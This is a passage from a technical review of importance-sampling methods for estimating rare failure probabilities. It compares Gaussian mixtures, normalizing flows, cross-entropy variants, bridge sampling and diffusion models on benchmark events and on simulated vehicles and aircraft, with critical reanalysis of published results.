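A proposal with finite variance can still give very inaccurate estimates, as the 100-dimensional linear event shows. The system fails when the sum of the inputs, divided by 10, exceeds 3.5, and P is 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. Lorek and colleagues trained one mixture of 16 Gaussians with the floor in place and used it for 20 separate estimates of 100,000 draws each. The theorem covers this proposal, but the estimates ranged from 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ to 7.8 × 10⁻⁴, and a typical one was too low by a factor of several thousand. The measured variance was on average 380 million times smaller than that of plain Monte Carlo, because a run with a tiny estimate also has a tiny sample variance.

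Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) explain in *The sample size required in importance sampling* why finite variance is the wrong requirement. Their theorem, mentioned earlier as an argument for forward KL, shows that roughly exp(KL(q*‖q)) draws are needed. At a typical failure, meaning a typical draw from q*, the log-ratio of q* to q is close to its average, which is the forward KL, so the weight is about P exp(KL). If the number of draws N is much smaller than exp(KL), a single such draw would add far more than P to the estimate. Since the estimate is P on average, most runs cannot contain such a draw, and their estimates are too low.

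In precise terms, with N = exp(KL + t) draws, the average relative error is at most

exp(−t/4) + 2 √Pr(log q*(x)/q(x) > KL + t/2), with x drawn from q*.

A matching bound shows that exp(KL − t) draws are usually too few. Both bounds are sharp only when t is large compared with the spread of the log-ratio. For plain Monte Carlo, the log-ratio is log(1/P) at every failure, so the rule gives the usual 1/P draws.

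In the linear event, only one direction matters for failure, so the ideal proposal leaves the other 99 directions standard normal. Suppose the fitted proposal has a variance below 1 in each of them and is otherwise perfect:

| Variance in the 99 directions | Relative second moment | exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 24 | 3.8 |
| 0.6 | 4 × 10¹² | 2,200 |
| 0.51 | 10⁵⁵ | 1.5 million |

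All four proposals have finite variance. The last needs more than a million draws, and a run of 100,000 would usually give an estimate far below the true value. Something like this probably happened in the experiment. A weighted fit that depends on a few draws with large weights leaves LₖLₖᵀ close to zero in most of the 100 directions, and the covariance there is then just above the floor.

*Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling* (Beh, Morio and Simatos, 2025) studies how such fits go wrong. The error of a weighted covariance estimate depends on the largest weight in the sample. In d dimensions, the number of draws required can grow like d^(1/λ), where λ is the smallest variance of the current proposal in any direction. With 100 inputs, that is on the order of 10,000 draws for λ = ½ and 100 million for λ = ¼. A proposal that is too narrow in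 even one direction therefore makes the next fit much noisier. The analysis assumes that P does not shrink as the dimension grows, so it is only suggestive for rare events.

The sample-size rule also explains why the collapsed Gaussian did so well with one input. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a linear threshold, the forward KL of the best Gaussian tends to ½ log(2π/e), or about 0.42, as failures become rarer. Any growing number of draws then gives an accurate estimate, however small P is, even though the variance is infinite. Beh, Flayac and colleagues suspect this convergence is slow, and that plain Monte Carlo may converge faster once it has enough draws to work at all.

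That result requires the Gaussian to be in exactly the right place. With more than one input, a fit can also get the direction of failure wrong. According to a formula from the same paper, a 30-degree error at a threshold of 4 raises exp(KL) from 1.5 to about 4,800 for the collapsed Gaussian, but only from 4 to 46 for a Gaussian with unit variance. A narrow proposal is very sensitive to errors in its position, which is a better practical argument for the floor than the infinite variance itself.

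### The tails of a flow

The theorem does not extend to normalizing flows, including the flow that Lorek and colleagues train as an optional last stage. None of their runs that used this flow failed, but they note that this does not prove that the variance is finite.

The best-known result about flow tails concerns a different danger. *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2019) proves that a Lipschitz map, which never stretches distances by more than some fixed factor, cannot turn a light-tailed base into a heavy-tailed distribution. The paper calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the average of exp(cX) is infinite for every positive c. The result applies to Real NVP and similar flows as usually built, with scales bounded by a tanh or sigmoid function. Unbounded exponential scales can produce heavier tails, but in practice they made training unstable. In one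 test, Jaini and colleagues fitted Real NVP to a Student-t distribution with two degrees of freedom. On their measure of tail heaviness, the target scored 0.81 and the fitted flow scored 0.15, the same as its Gaussian base.

If the nominal distribution p is heavy-tailed and failures extend along its tail, any light-tailed proposal gives an estimator with infinite variance, however well it fits elsewhere. Engineers can avoid the problem by sampling normal inputs and making the transformation to heavy-tailed variables part of the failure function. Lorek and colleagues do this in a test with a sum of lognormal asset prices by sampling the logarithms of the prices.

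With normal inputs, the proposal doesn't need heavy tails, but its variance can still be infinite if the flow compresses the space too much. The argument behind the mixture theorem gives a condition that prevents this. Suppose the base is standard normal and the map T never shrinks distances by more than a factor M. Then the inverse map takes x to a point no farther from the origin than M|x| + c, for some constant c. If the amount T stretches distances is also bounded, q(x) is at least a constant times exp(−(M|x| + c)²/2). The ratio p²/q is then integrable, and the variance of the weights finite, if M is below √2, which corresponds to the variance floor of ½.

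Ordinary flows do not meet this condition. A single coupling layer with log-scales between −1 and 1 can shrink a coordinate by a factor of 2.7, and a flow stacks many layers. The two-layer flow described earlier for the two disks scales one coordinate by 0.3, which gives a tail variance of 0.09. This is harmless because the disks are bounded, but the estimator would have infinite variance if the failure region extended without limit in that direction.

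### Heavier tails for flows

Jaini and colleagues replace the Gaussian base with a Student-t distribution and learn its degrees of freedom during training. In the test above, the new flow scored 0.80 against the target's 0.81. Such bases have a weakness because the layers mix coordinates. Wherever coordinates with different tails interact, the heaviest tail dominates, according to *Stick-Breaking Mixture Normalizing Flows with Component-Wise Tail Adaptation for Variational Inference* (2025).

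Hickling and Prangle object that neural networks train badly on extreme inputs. They trained small networks to predict a value equal to one of 100 inputs plus noise, where the best possible squared error is 1. The errors were close to 1 when the inputs were nearly normal. When the inputs followed a Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom, the median error was 336 for one type of network and about 100,000 for another.

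Their alternative keeps the Gaussian base and adds the heavy tails in a final layer. For each coordinate z it computes

R(z) = μ + σ (s/λ) [erfc(|z|/√2)^(−λ) − 1],

where s is the sign of z and erfc(|z|/√2) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies farther from zero than z. As z grows, this probability shrinks and the negative power makes the output grow very fast. A larger λ gives a heavier tail. In a 50-dimensional test with very heavy tails, trained by reverse KL, the effective sample size was 57% of the draws when training also learned λ and 75% when λ was set to the known true value. Flows with heavy-tailed bases reached 2% and 8%.

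This layer always produces heavy tails, which is a drawback for failure studies with normal inputs. Hickling and Prangle also found it hard to improve results on real Bayesian problems, where tails heavy enough to matter were rare.

A simpler remedy, which needs no retraining, is to widen the whole proposal. *Estimating Marginal Likelihoods in Likelihood-Free Inference via Neural Density Estimation* (2025) does this by multiplying the variance of the trained flow's base by a factor of at least 1. If the flow was a perfect fit, a factor of 1.5 multiplies the second moment by 1.06 per input, which compounds to 1.8 for 10 inputs and about 360 for 100. Raising the collapsed Gaussian's variance from 0.0467 to ½ would take a factor of 10.7.

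### A second component that caps the weights

A defensive mixture with a nominal share ε caps every weight at 1/ε in any number of dimensions, so the second moment is at most P/ε and the variance is finite for any flow. A Cauchy component, like the one FAMIS uses for exploration, also bounds the weights, but its cap grows by a factor of 1.52 with every input. *Learned proposals in trans-dimensional inference are optimal at equilibrium, not during assembly* (2026) uses a similar safeguard in a Markov chain method that mixes a flow's proposals with the prior distribution at a weight of 0.15.

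The cap can still be very loose. For the event X > 4, mixing a 10% share of the nominal distribution into the collapsed Gaussian lowers the relative variance from infinity to about 150. Most of the remaining variance comes from inputs between 5.4 and 6, where the weights approach 10, or about 300,000 times P. A typical run would contain no draws from this range and would return much the same estimate as before.

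A broad component placed among the failures works much better. If the 10% share comes instead from a Gaussian with mean 4.2256 and variance 1, the relative variance is about 0.7, compared with 4.5 for that Gaussian alone. The first step of the mixture proof also holds when the other component is a flow, so adding one Gaussian with the nominal covariance makes the variance finite whatever the flow's tails. With many inputs, the position of that Gaussian matters, and choosing it requires knowing roughly where the failures are.

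## What flows add when the failure region is unknown

Papers on flows for rare events tend to claim both that a flow fits a known failure region more closely than a Gaussian mixture does and that it helps find unknown ones. The published tests are almost entirely about fitting known regions.

### Fitting regions that a search has found

Lorek and colleagues provide the cleanest test, because they ran the same pipeline with and without its flow stage. A search finds the failures with a mixture of 16 Gaussians, a KL fit refines the mixture while keeping its covariances above the floor, and the flow reshapes the result. The table gives coefficients of variation in percent, from 100,000 final draws. The last column gives results for the best mixture they trained with either KL direction, without the search or the floor.

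| Event (inputs) | Reverse KL | Reverse KL + flow | Forward KL | Forward KL + flow | Best mixture, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two disks (2) | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Four branches (2) | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Curved boundary (2) | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Lognormal sum above 40,000 (10) | 1.98 | 1.14 | 0.68 | 0.62 | not reported |
| Powell (40) | 4.3 | 3.0 | 18 | 12 | 0.86 |
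| ResNet (62) | 0.68 | 0.62 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.87 |
| Linear (100) | 0.61 | 0.54 | 19 | 18 | 0.27 |

The flow lowered the coefficient of variation in every row, but by very different amounts. On the two disks, it fell from 0.724% to 0.395% after the reverse-KL fit, which makes the variance 3.4 times smaller. On ResNet, it fell from 0.680% to 0.624%, which reduces the variance by only 16%. On the lognormal sum, the gain depended on the number of components. With six instead of 16, adding the flow to the forward-KL fit raised the coefficient of variation from 0.73% to 0.80%.

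The published coefficient of variation for plain Monte Carlo on the two disks, 0.39%, is almost certainly a misprint. It equals the best flow's, but with 0.48 expected failures per run, the true value is about 140%. In every column of the 16-component tables, the plain Monte Carlo entry repeats the figure in the last method's row. The error carries over into the paper's summary, which names plain Monte Carlo as the best baseline on all three two-dimensional events. The variance-reduction factor for the two disks is also too high. Lorek and colleagues average it over the four runs in which plain Monte Carlo found any failures, and get 777,000 for the flow after reverse KL. Using the exact variance of plain Monte Carlo gives about 134,000.

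The ResNet row is a weak test of flexibility. To save computing time, Lorek and colleagues replaced the network's loss with a first-order Taylor expansion, which makes the score a weighted sum of the 62 inputs. The failure set is then a half-space, and only one direction matters. A single Gaussian with the nominal covariance, centred on the average failure, would have a coefficient of variation of about 0.66% on this event, as good as the refined mixture of 16 and nearly as good as the flow. The linear event is a half-space by design, and a single Gaussian chosen the same way would reach about 0.63%. The lognormal sum's failure set is also close to a half-space, since the most volatile of its ten prices passes 40,000 on its own with probability 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, while the whole event has probability 4.7 × 10⁻⁴.

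That leaves Powell as the only test with many inputs and a curved boundary, but it is unusual. The printed threshold makes sense only if failure means a small value of the Powell function. The failure set is then bounded and contains the origin, which is the most likely input. A proposal doesn't need wide tails to cover that set, so the covariance floor only keeps the mixture too broad. The flow recovers part of the loss, going from 4.3% to 3.0%, but the mixture without the floor reached 0.86%.

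The flow therefore helps in these experiments partly by undoing the floor, which also removes the guarantee of finite variance. Mixtures without the floor beat the flow on the curved boundary, Powell and the linear event, but lost to it on the two disks, the four branches and ResNet. However, a user could not simply drop the floor, because some of the mixtures trained without it failed.

The small gains with many inputs may also be due to the small size of the flow, and a larger one might have helped more on Powell. Lorek and colleagues used 48 coupling layers with 1,024 hidden units per network in two dimensions, but only 32 layers with 32 hidden units in higher dimensions. They trained both sizes for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

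### Which KL direction worked where

The table is a better comparison of the KL directions than most because all its refined mixtures start from the same kind of search. Neither direction outperforms the other overall.

Forward and reverse KL tie on the two disks, and forward KL is slightly ahead on the other two-dimensional events. Forward KL is much better on the lognormal sum, at 0.68% against 1.98%, and the gap persists when the threshold is 20,000 (0.75% against 3.1%) or 500,000 (1.8% against 6.4%). Reverse KL is better with 40 or more inputs. It was about four times as precise as forward KL on Powell, three times on ResNet and 31 times on the linear event. On a ResNet variant with 174 inputs, reverse KL gave 0.68% and forward KL 14.5%. On that variant, Powell and the linear event, forward-KL refinement made the proposal worse than it was after the search. The noise in the importance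 weights, which grows with the number of inputs, explains much of this.

Reverse KL has a different weakness, its sensitivity to the width of the sigmoid that softens the failure indicator. On the two disks, Lorek and colleagues found that it performed well only within a fairly narrow range of widths. They scale the width with the spread of the scores, which should adapt it to any problem, but they also restrict it to between 0.02 and 0.8. Scores in the lognormal event run into the tens of thousands, so unless the code rescales them, a width of 0.8 makes the sigmoid practically a hard indicator and brings back the difficulties of training on one. This may be why reverse KL did poorly there, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Powell scores run into the thousands and reverse KL still performed best on that event.

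The failed forward-KL experiment by Gao and colleagues is little help here because their estimator gave a near-zero loss to flows that had moved entirely off the target. The effective sample size of the failing draws after the search is a more practical guide. If 25,000 simulations yield the equivalent of only a few dozen equally weighted failures, a forward-KL fit has very little data to learn from.

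### Counting the training calls

The comparison above counts the 100,000 final draws but not training. The search takes 25,000 simulator calls per round, and each later stage trains on batches of 25,000. The published settings leave unclear whether the flow reuses one batch throughout, which would take 25,000 calls, or draws a new batch at each of its 1,000 steps, which would take 25 million.

Even the version with fewer training calls is hard to justify at ordinary precision. The flow's training draws come from the refined mixture, so they can also serve as an importance-sampling estimate. On the two disks, 25,000 of them give a coefficient of variation of 1.4% before the flow is trained. Training the flow reduces total calls only if the target coefficient of variation is below about 1.2%. This threshold is 0.54% on ResNet and 6% on Powell, where the mixture fits worst, so a flow is worth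 considering on Powell. For a 10% coefficient of variation on the two disks, the refined mixture needs about 520 final draws and the flow about 160, so training takes 25,000 calls to save about 360.

Differences in budget also make results hard to compare between papers. For the two disks, Lorek and colleagues list the NOFIS error of 0.11 in the same column as their own flow's 0.003. But Gao and colleagues made their final NOFIS estimate from 20 to 50 draws, not 100,000. They also measured error in base-10 logarithms, while Lorek and colleagues appear to use natural logarithms, which would turn 0.11 into 0.25. For ResNet, the two papers used different functions, since only Gao and colleagues ran the actual network.

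Converting each reported error into the chi-square divergence it implies makes the comparison fairer, because the divergence does not depend on the number of final draws. For FAMIS, the table uses the results with 100 simulations per iteration.

| Proposal for the two disks | Training calls | Final draws | Implied χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOFIS | 32,000 | 20 to 50 | 2 to 5 |
| FAMIS, two components | 70,000 | 2,000 | 0.4 |
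| FAMIS, four components | 70,000 | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| Search and KL refinement | 25,000 per search round, plus at least 25,000 | 100,000 | 5.2 |
| Search, refinement and flow | at least 25,000 more | 100,000 | 1.6 |

With 100,000 final draws, the NOFIS flow would have had a coefficient of variation between 0.45% and 0.71%, at least as good as the refined mixture's, after only 32,000 training calls. The estimate is rough because the reported error also includes variation between training runs, but by this estimate the apparent gap of nearly two orders of magnitude shrinks to a modest difference. To reach a 10% coefficient of variation, every proposal in the table needs fewer than 600 final draws, so training accounts for nearly all the calls.

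FAMIS has the best fit, though some of its reported errors look too small. With batches of 1,000, Helal and Elvira report a relative error of 0.2% on the two disks. With the stated 2,000 final draws, that implies a χ² of 0.008. FAMIS trains its flow on a softened target. At the sharpest setting they recommend, a flow that matched this target perfectly would still put about 8% of its draws outside the disks and have an error of about 0.7%. They may have used more final draws or a sharper target than the paper describes. The results for batches of 100 don't have this problem.

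In NOFIS's illustrations, the flow matches the two leaves almost perfectly, but training it took two million simulation calls. With 32,000 calls, it still captured both leaves, but less accurately.

### Tests with 100 to 300 inputs

Helal and Elvira compared FAMIS with REIN and subset simulation on an event whose score combines the sum of all inputs with three steep penalty terms. They ran each method 100 times. The entries are coefficients of variation, with the average error in natural logarithms in brackets.

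| Inputs | P | FAMIS | REIN | Subset simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.43 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.0% (0.060) | 12.0% (0.120) | 23.4% (0.197) |
| 200 | 3.55 × 10⁻⁷ | 10.3% (0.101) | 15.5% (0.158) | 25.0% (0.201) |
| 300 | 3.71 × 10⁻⁷ | 13.0% (0.120) | 12.8% (0.134) | 25.5% (0.208) |

FAMIS used 72,000 simulator calls per run, including training. Subset simulation, with 50,000 samples per level and the usual tenfold reduction in probability between levels, would have used about 320,000. For the same number of calls, its variance would therefore be about 70 times that of FAMIS with 100 inputs and 17 times with 300. This is the strongest published evidence that a flow-based proposal can reduce the number of calls when there are many inputs. FAMIS's advantage in precision over REIN, however, disappears at 300 inputs.

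The event is easier than its dimension suggests. The penalties involve only nine of the inputs, in three fixed combinations, and the rest enter only through the sum, so four directions matter whether there are 100 inputs or 300. The score is convex, so the failure set is a single convex region with one most likely point. A flow that starts near the identity has to learn the shape in four directions and leave the others unchanged.

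A second test used Neal's funnel, a distribution in which the last input, x_d, sets the spread of all the others. The last input is standard normal, and the others are normal with variance exp(x_d). The system fails inside a ball centred at −6 on the last axis, so there is again only one failure region.

| Inputs | P | FAMIS, mean estimate | REIN, mean estimate | REIN, printed variation | REIN, average log error |
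|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.10 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.10 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.87% | 0.007 |
| 31 | 1.87 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.87 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.90% | 1.36 |
| 51 | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.36 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.03 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.32% | 6.05 |
| 101 | 6.85 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.74 × 10⁻⁶ | no result | no result | no result |

REIN clearly underestimated the failure probability, but the printed variation makes its estimates look more consistent than they were. If its estimates with 51 inputs had varied by only 3.32% around 3.03 × 10⁻⁶, every run would have had a log error of about 1.5. The reported average is 6.05, a factor of more than 400. The figures make sense if 3.32 and 1.90 are ratios, or 332% and 190%. In that case, most runs gave estimates that were far too small, and a few much larger ones raised the mean. Helal and Elvira describe some methods in this test as stable but biased. REIN was more likely erratic, which is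 less dangerous because an engineer who repeated the run would see that the estimates differed.

FAMIS's average log error stayed at or below 0.075 throughout, and it used 72,000 calls against REIN's 305,000. The paper does not remove FAMIS's features one at a time, so it is hard to tell which of them made the difference. The problem has only one failure region, so the ability to cover several cannot be the reason. Methods without flows also worked. Subset simulation had average log errors between 0.09 and 0.22. ASTPA, a Markov chain method, had errors of 0.07 to 0.13 with fewer calls than FAMIS, according to results taken from ASTPA's own paper.

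### Safe-ICE and the Powell event

A recent cross-entropy method without a flow did much worse in a test with 40 inputs. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) builds on an earlier variant that replaces the failure indicator with Φ(−g(x)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Every draw then contributes to the fit, not just those below a threshold. Each round, the method lowers σ to a value that keeps the weights' coefficient of variation near a target.

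Their method, Safe-ICE, starts with about 20 mixture components, each modelling an input's direction and its distance from the origin separately. A penalty on the mixture shares removes redundant components during fitting. Safe-ICE also adds a heavy-tailed component to the proposal and reduces that component's share as the run progresses. Gao and Karniadakis report faster convergence and more accurate estimates than with the earlier variant, and say the method finds a suitable number of components without manual tuning.

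Lorek and colleagues tested Safe-ICE on only a few events because the public implementation they used was slow. On the four-branch event it returned 2.18 × 10⁻³, against a true value of 2.23 × 10⁻³. On a Powell event with four inputs it returned 2.78 × 10⁻⁵, about 12% below the reference. With 40 inputs it collapsed and returned 9 × 10⁻²⁴, when the answer is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁵.

They take this as a sign that cross-entropy updates become unstable in high dimensions. That may be right, but Powell is an unfavourable event for this particular method. Its failures surround the origin, while the heavy-tailed component sends draws outwards. The Powell function also keeps its value when every input changes sign, so every failure point has a matching one in the opposite direction, and a component that concentrates around a single direction fits them poorly. One result from someone else's code on one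 event is weak evidence about 40-dimensional problems in general.

### Components, batches and missed regions

All of FAMIS's failure events with several regions are two-dimensional. Helal and Elvira varied the number of mixture components on these events. The entries are relative errors in percent.

| Event | 2 components, batch 50 | 4 components, batch 50 | 2 components, batch 1,000 | 4 components, batch 1,000 |
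|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two disks | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ring | 4.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Product, \|x₁x₂\| ≥ 10 | 51 | 3.3 | 38 | 1.4 |
| Four petals | 14 | 12 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Four branches | 8.3 | 18 | 4.8 | 2.6 |

On the four branches, doubling the number of components more than doubled the error at a batch size of 50 and nearly halved it at 1,000. Lorek and colleagues also found that adding components can hurt. On the lognormal sum with a threshold of 500,000, going from six components to 16 raised the coefficient of variation from 2.8% to 6.4% after reverse KL and left it unchanged after forward KL. That event is close to a single half-space, so the extra components had nothing useful to cover.

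The product event is the most informative row, because a lack of exploration does not explain its large errors. With batches of 1,000 and a Cauchy scale of one, a run would include about 175,000 exploration draws, about 5,900 of them in each of the four failure regions. Most of these would land too far out to matter, but roughly 170 per region would fall within one unit of the region's most likely failure. The simulator had therefore labelled failures in all four regions, yet the two-component proposal still had a typical error of 38%. A flow can in principle bend two Gaussians over four regions, but covering them took more components in practice.

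None of these results shows that a flow can find failures on its own. In the pipeline of Lorek and colleagues, Gaussian mixtures find the failures before the flow starts. In FAMIS, exploration relies on Cauchy draws and a softened target, and there is no comparison with an ordinary Gaussian mixture given the same exploration. NOFIS comes closest because it started from a single normal distribution and reached both disks, but falling thresholds guided it there. Its average error also doesn't show that it reached both disks in every run. Missing one disk gives an error of 0.30 orders of magnitude, so 20 runs with an average error of 0.11 could include as many as seven misses.

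Discovery is even harder to judge from the experiments of Lorek and colleagues because they appear to have trained each proposal once and then used it for 20 separate estimates, which tests the search only once. Their coefficients of variation also seem to come from the weights within each run. For the unstable forward-KL baseline on the linear event, the paper reports 64%, although the 20 estimates varied by more than 400% of their mean. On the two disks, comparison with the known probability confirms that the proposal covered both, but a real study would not have a known probability to compare against.

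The best evidence that a flexible model helps with several regions comes from the variational autoencoder described earlier, which is not a flow. It found both peaks of a ten-dimensional target far more often than a Gaussian mixture did. A direct test would compare a flow with a Gaussian mixture on an event with ten or more inputs and a failure region that following lower scores does not lead to. Each model would get the same number of simulator calls, including those used for training. Retraining both many times would show how often each one misses the region.

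## Learned proposals for vehicles, aircraft and language models

Most of the test events so far have an explicit failure set, so researchers can check whether a proposal has missed part of it. They can't write down the failure set of an autopilot or a language model, so they usually test learned samplers on these systems by comparing them with a very large run of plain simulation. That run can also miss small failure regions. If it contains n failures, it has a 95% chance of including a given region only if the region holds at least about 3/n of the failure probability.

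### How a trajectory becomes one input vector

A simulated flight or drive involves new random disturbances at every time step, such as sensor noise or gusts of wind. If everything else in the simulation is deterministic, the full list of disturbances determines the outcome and can serve as the input x. With m disturbances per step and T steps, x has m × T entries. If the disturbances are independent across steps, the nominal density of x is a product of T factors. The score g(x) summarizes the whole run, for example as the smallest distance between two cars minus a safety limit.

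The dimension therefore grows in proportion to the time horizon. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, add noise to six sensor readings of a simulated F-16 fighter at each of 200 steps, for 1,200 inputs in total. Since second moments multiply across independent inputs, a chi-square divergence of 0.01 in each would give the whole vector a divergence of about 150,000. Plain Monte Carlo has a divergence of about 9,000 on this problem, where P is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

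A coarser description of the disturbances keeps the vector short. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) uses 100 numbers for the wind during a rocket landing and 24 for the shape of a race track. However, the estimate leaves out any failure caused by a disturbance that the description cannot represent.

### Neural bridge sampling

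Sinha and colleagues brought flows into this field, but not as proposals. Their method moves a population of draws through a series of unnormalized densities

ρₖ(x) = p(x) exp(−βₖ max(g(x), 0)),

where β₀ is zero and each later βₖ is larger. Gibson and colleagues later used the same penalty at a single fixed strength. Write Zₖ for the integral of ρₖ, so that Z₀ = 1. Each stage has five steps:

1. Use the current draws to choose the next β, so that Z shrinks by no more than a preset factor.
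2. Resample the draws in proportion to ρₖ₊₁/ρₖ.
3. Move each draw with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a Markov chain method that follows the gradients of log p and g.
4. Train a flow that maps the moved draws to a standard normal distribution.
5. Estimate the ratio Zₖ₊₁/Zₖ.

The method stops when enough draws fail. The last density equals p on the failure set, so P is the product of all the ratios times the share of final draws that fail.

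Bridge sampling supplies the ratios:

Zₖ₊₁/Zₖ = (average over ρₖ of √(ρₖ₊₁/ρₖ)) / (average over ρₖ₊₁ of √(ρₖ/ρₖ₊₁)).

The top average equals the integral of √(ρₖρₖ₊₁) divided by Zₖ, and the bottom one equals the same integral divided by Zₖ₊₁, so the integral cancels and leaves Zₖ₊₁/Zₖ. The estimate is noisy when the two densities barely overlap. Passing each density through its own flow makes both look like a standard normal, so they overlap almost completely. An invertible map doesn't change the integral of a density, so with enough well-mixed draws a badly trained flow makes the estimate noisier without shifting it. In ordinary importance sampling, the flow also has to produce the failures.

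Training the flow takes no simulator calls, and using it in the ratios takes two extra calls per draw in each stage. The Markov chain steps account for most of the computation, since each needs both the value and the gradient of g. The race-track simulator provides no gradients, so Sinha and colleagues took them from a Gaussian-process approximation.

Every method had the same number of simulator calls, between 50,000 and 100,000 depending on the problem. The table shows typical relative errors, converted from mean-square errors over ten trials. "Splitting" is adaptive multilevel splitting.

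| Problem | P | Plain Monte Carlo | Splitting | Bridge, no flow | Bridge with flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two corners (2 inputs) | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
| Hill-climbing car (2) | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 (100) | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 (100) | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| Racing controller A (24) | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
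| Racing controller B (24) | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

The flow made the biggest difference for the hill-climbing car and the two racing controllers. The car's failure set is very irregular, which slows the Markov chains. Without the flow, both adaptive methods did worse than plain simulation. On the first rocket, the flow hardly mattered.

The results also show why such estimates are useful. Other researchers had formally verified the hill-climbing controller for starts from rest, but it fails about once in 60,000 runs when the car starts with a slight random velocity. The two racing controllers earn almost the same average reward, 903 and 899, but the first fails catastrophically more than twice as often.

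The reference values for the rockets come from 50 million plain simulations. These produced about 1,150 failures for the first rocket, enough to reveal any region with at least 0.3% of the failure probability. The racing simulations took up to a minute each, so the reference runs stopped at two million simulations. Controller B failed about 19 times in those runs, which could easily have missed a region with a tenth of the failure probability. The errors in the table for the racing controllers measure only the spread between trials, so they would not reveal a region that every trial missed.

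### Searching in a flow's latent space

In *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues run ordinary simulations, record the final state of each one, and fit a flow to those states by maximum likelihood. This avoids the long disturbance vector. The final state has eight numbers for a racing car drifting around a corner and 12 for an F-16 pulling out of a dive, regardless of how many time steps the simulation took.

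The outcomes can form a complicated shape, with failures in separate areas that a Gaussian fits poorly, as in the two-disk event. The inverse of the flow maps the outcomes to a latent space, where they roughly follow a standard normal distribution. The cross-entropy method usually starts from this same distribution, so its first batch spreads evenly over everything the simulator can produce. The method then adapts its proposal in the latent space, and the flow maps the draws back to outcomes.

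The search also needs a score that decreases as draws get closer to failure. Kruse and colleagues take a set of points that represent a failure region, map them to the latent space and compute the smallest ellipsoid that contains them. The score is a draw's distance to this ellipsoid, scaled by the ellipsoid's shape, and any draw inside it counts as a failure. With several regions, the score is the distance to the nearest one. An ellipsoid usually includes some safe outcomes, which they consider a useful safety margin.

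They ran the cross-entropy method and a sequential sampler, which moves draws with Markov chains, in both spaces. Coverage is the share of real failures with at least one generated sample nearby. The errors are averages and standard deviations over 100 trials for the car and 20 for the aircraft.

| System and method | Error of estimate | Coverage | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, cross-entropy, latent | −4.0% ± 1.1% | 0.81 | 29,900 |
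| Car, cross-entropy, original | −1.0% ± 66% | 0.56 | 34,200 |
| Car, sequential, latent | −3.6% ± 3.2% | 0.79 | 61,200 |
| Car, sequential, original | +6.0% ± 28% | 0.71 | 63,150 |
| F-16, cross-entropy, latent | −61.5% ± 0.1% | 0.59 | 300,000 |
| F-16, cross-entropy, original | −100% ± 0% | 0.02 | 895,000 |
| F-16, sequential, latent | −61.4% ± 0.3% | 0.58 | 622,500 |
| F-16, sequential, original | −99.9% ± 0.3% | 0.10 | 652,500 |

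The latent space makes the search easier, but the F-16 estimates illustrate the danger described earlier. Two different samplers gave estimates that are about 61% too low and agree with each other to within a fraction of a percentage point, so the error probably lies in what the samplers share, the flow and the ellipsoids. The weights compare the proposal with the flow's latent distribution, not with the simulator. The method therefore estimates the probability that the flow assigns to the ellipsoids, and drawing more samples cannot correct an error in either.

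The samples in the table are draws from the flow, so they require no simulator calls. All the simulation happens beforehand, in 500,000 training runs for the car and one million for the aircraft. The failure probabilities are 0.0062 and 0.0043, so those runs contained about 3,100 and 4,300 failures. Counting those failures would estimate P with a coefficient of variation below 2%, better than any method in the table. The approach could still be useful if an engineer kept changing the definition of failure and wanted fresh failure samples each time.

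The researchers defined these failure sets, so the sets were also known in advance. For the F-16, an outcome counted as a failure if the pitch was very high or the altitude very low, and the researchers built the ellipsoids from training outcomes that met one condition or the other. The experiment therefore tests how well a sampler reaches two regions whose locations it is given.

### Diffusion models of failures

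Delecki and colleagues go back to the full disturbance vector and replace the flow with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a sample by gradually removing the noise. Their training loop resembles the cross-entropy method. The model takes a desired score as an extra input, and in each round it generates 10,000 disturbance sequences for scores between the current threshold and failure. The simulator scores them, the threshold drops to a low quantile of the results, and the model trains on every sequence so far that scored below the previous threshold. The method needs no gradients from the simulator.

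On the F-16, 69% of the sequences from the trained diffusion model led to failure, and coverage was 0.98. A two-component Gaussian mixture trained by cross-entropy had a coverage of 0.34, with large differences between runs. Adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to look for a likely failure, had a coverage of 0.002. On a simulated moon landing with 400 inputs, the diffusion model's coverage was 0.88, while the mixture found no failures. Stress testing produced failures in 91% of its runs, but its coverage was only 0.03 because the failures were so similar.

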